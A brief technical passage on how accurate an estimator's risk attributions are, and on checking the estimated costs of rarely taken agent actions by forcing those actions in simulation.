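The accuracy of these attributions would depend on the estimator. In tests by Shefin and colleagues, its risk estimates had errors of up to about a third. Errors are likely to be largest for actions that the trained agent almost never takes, because the estimator has few examples of them. A coalition policy may take those actions often, so the engineer should check their estimated costs by forcing the agent to take them in simulation.
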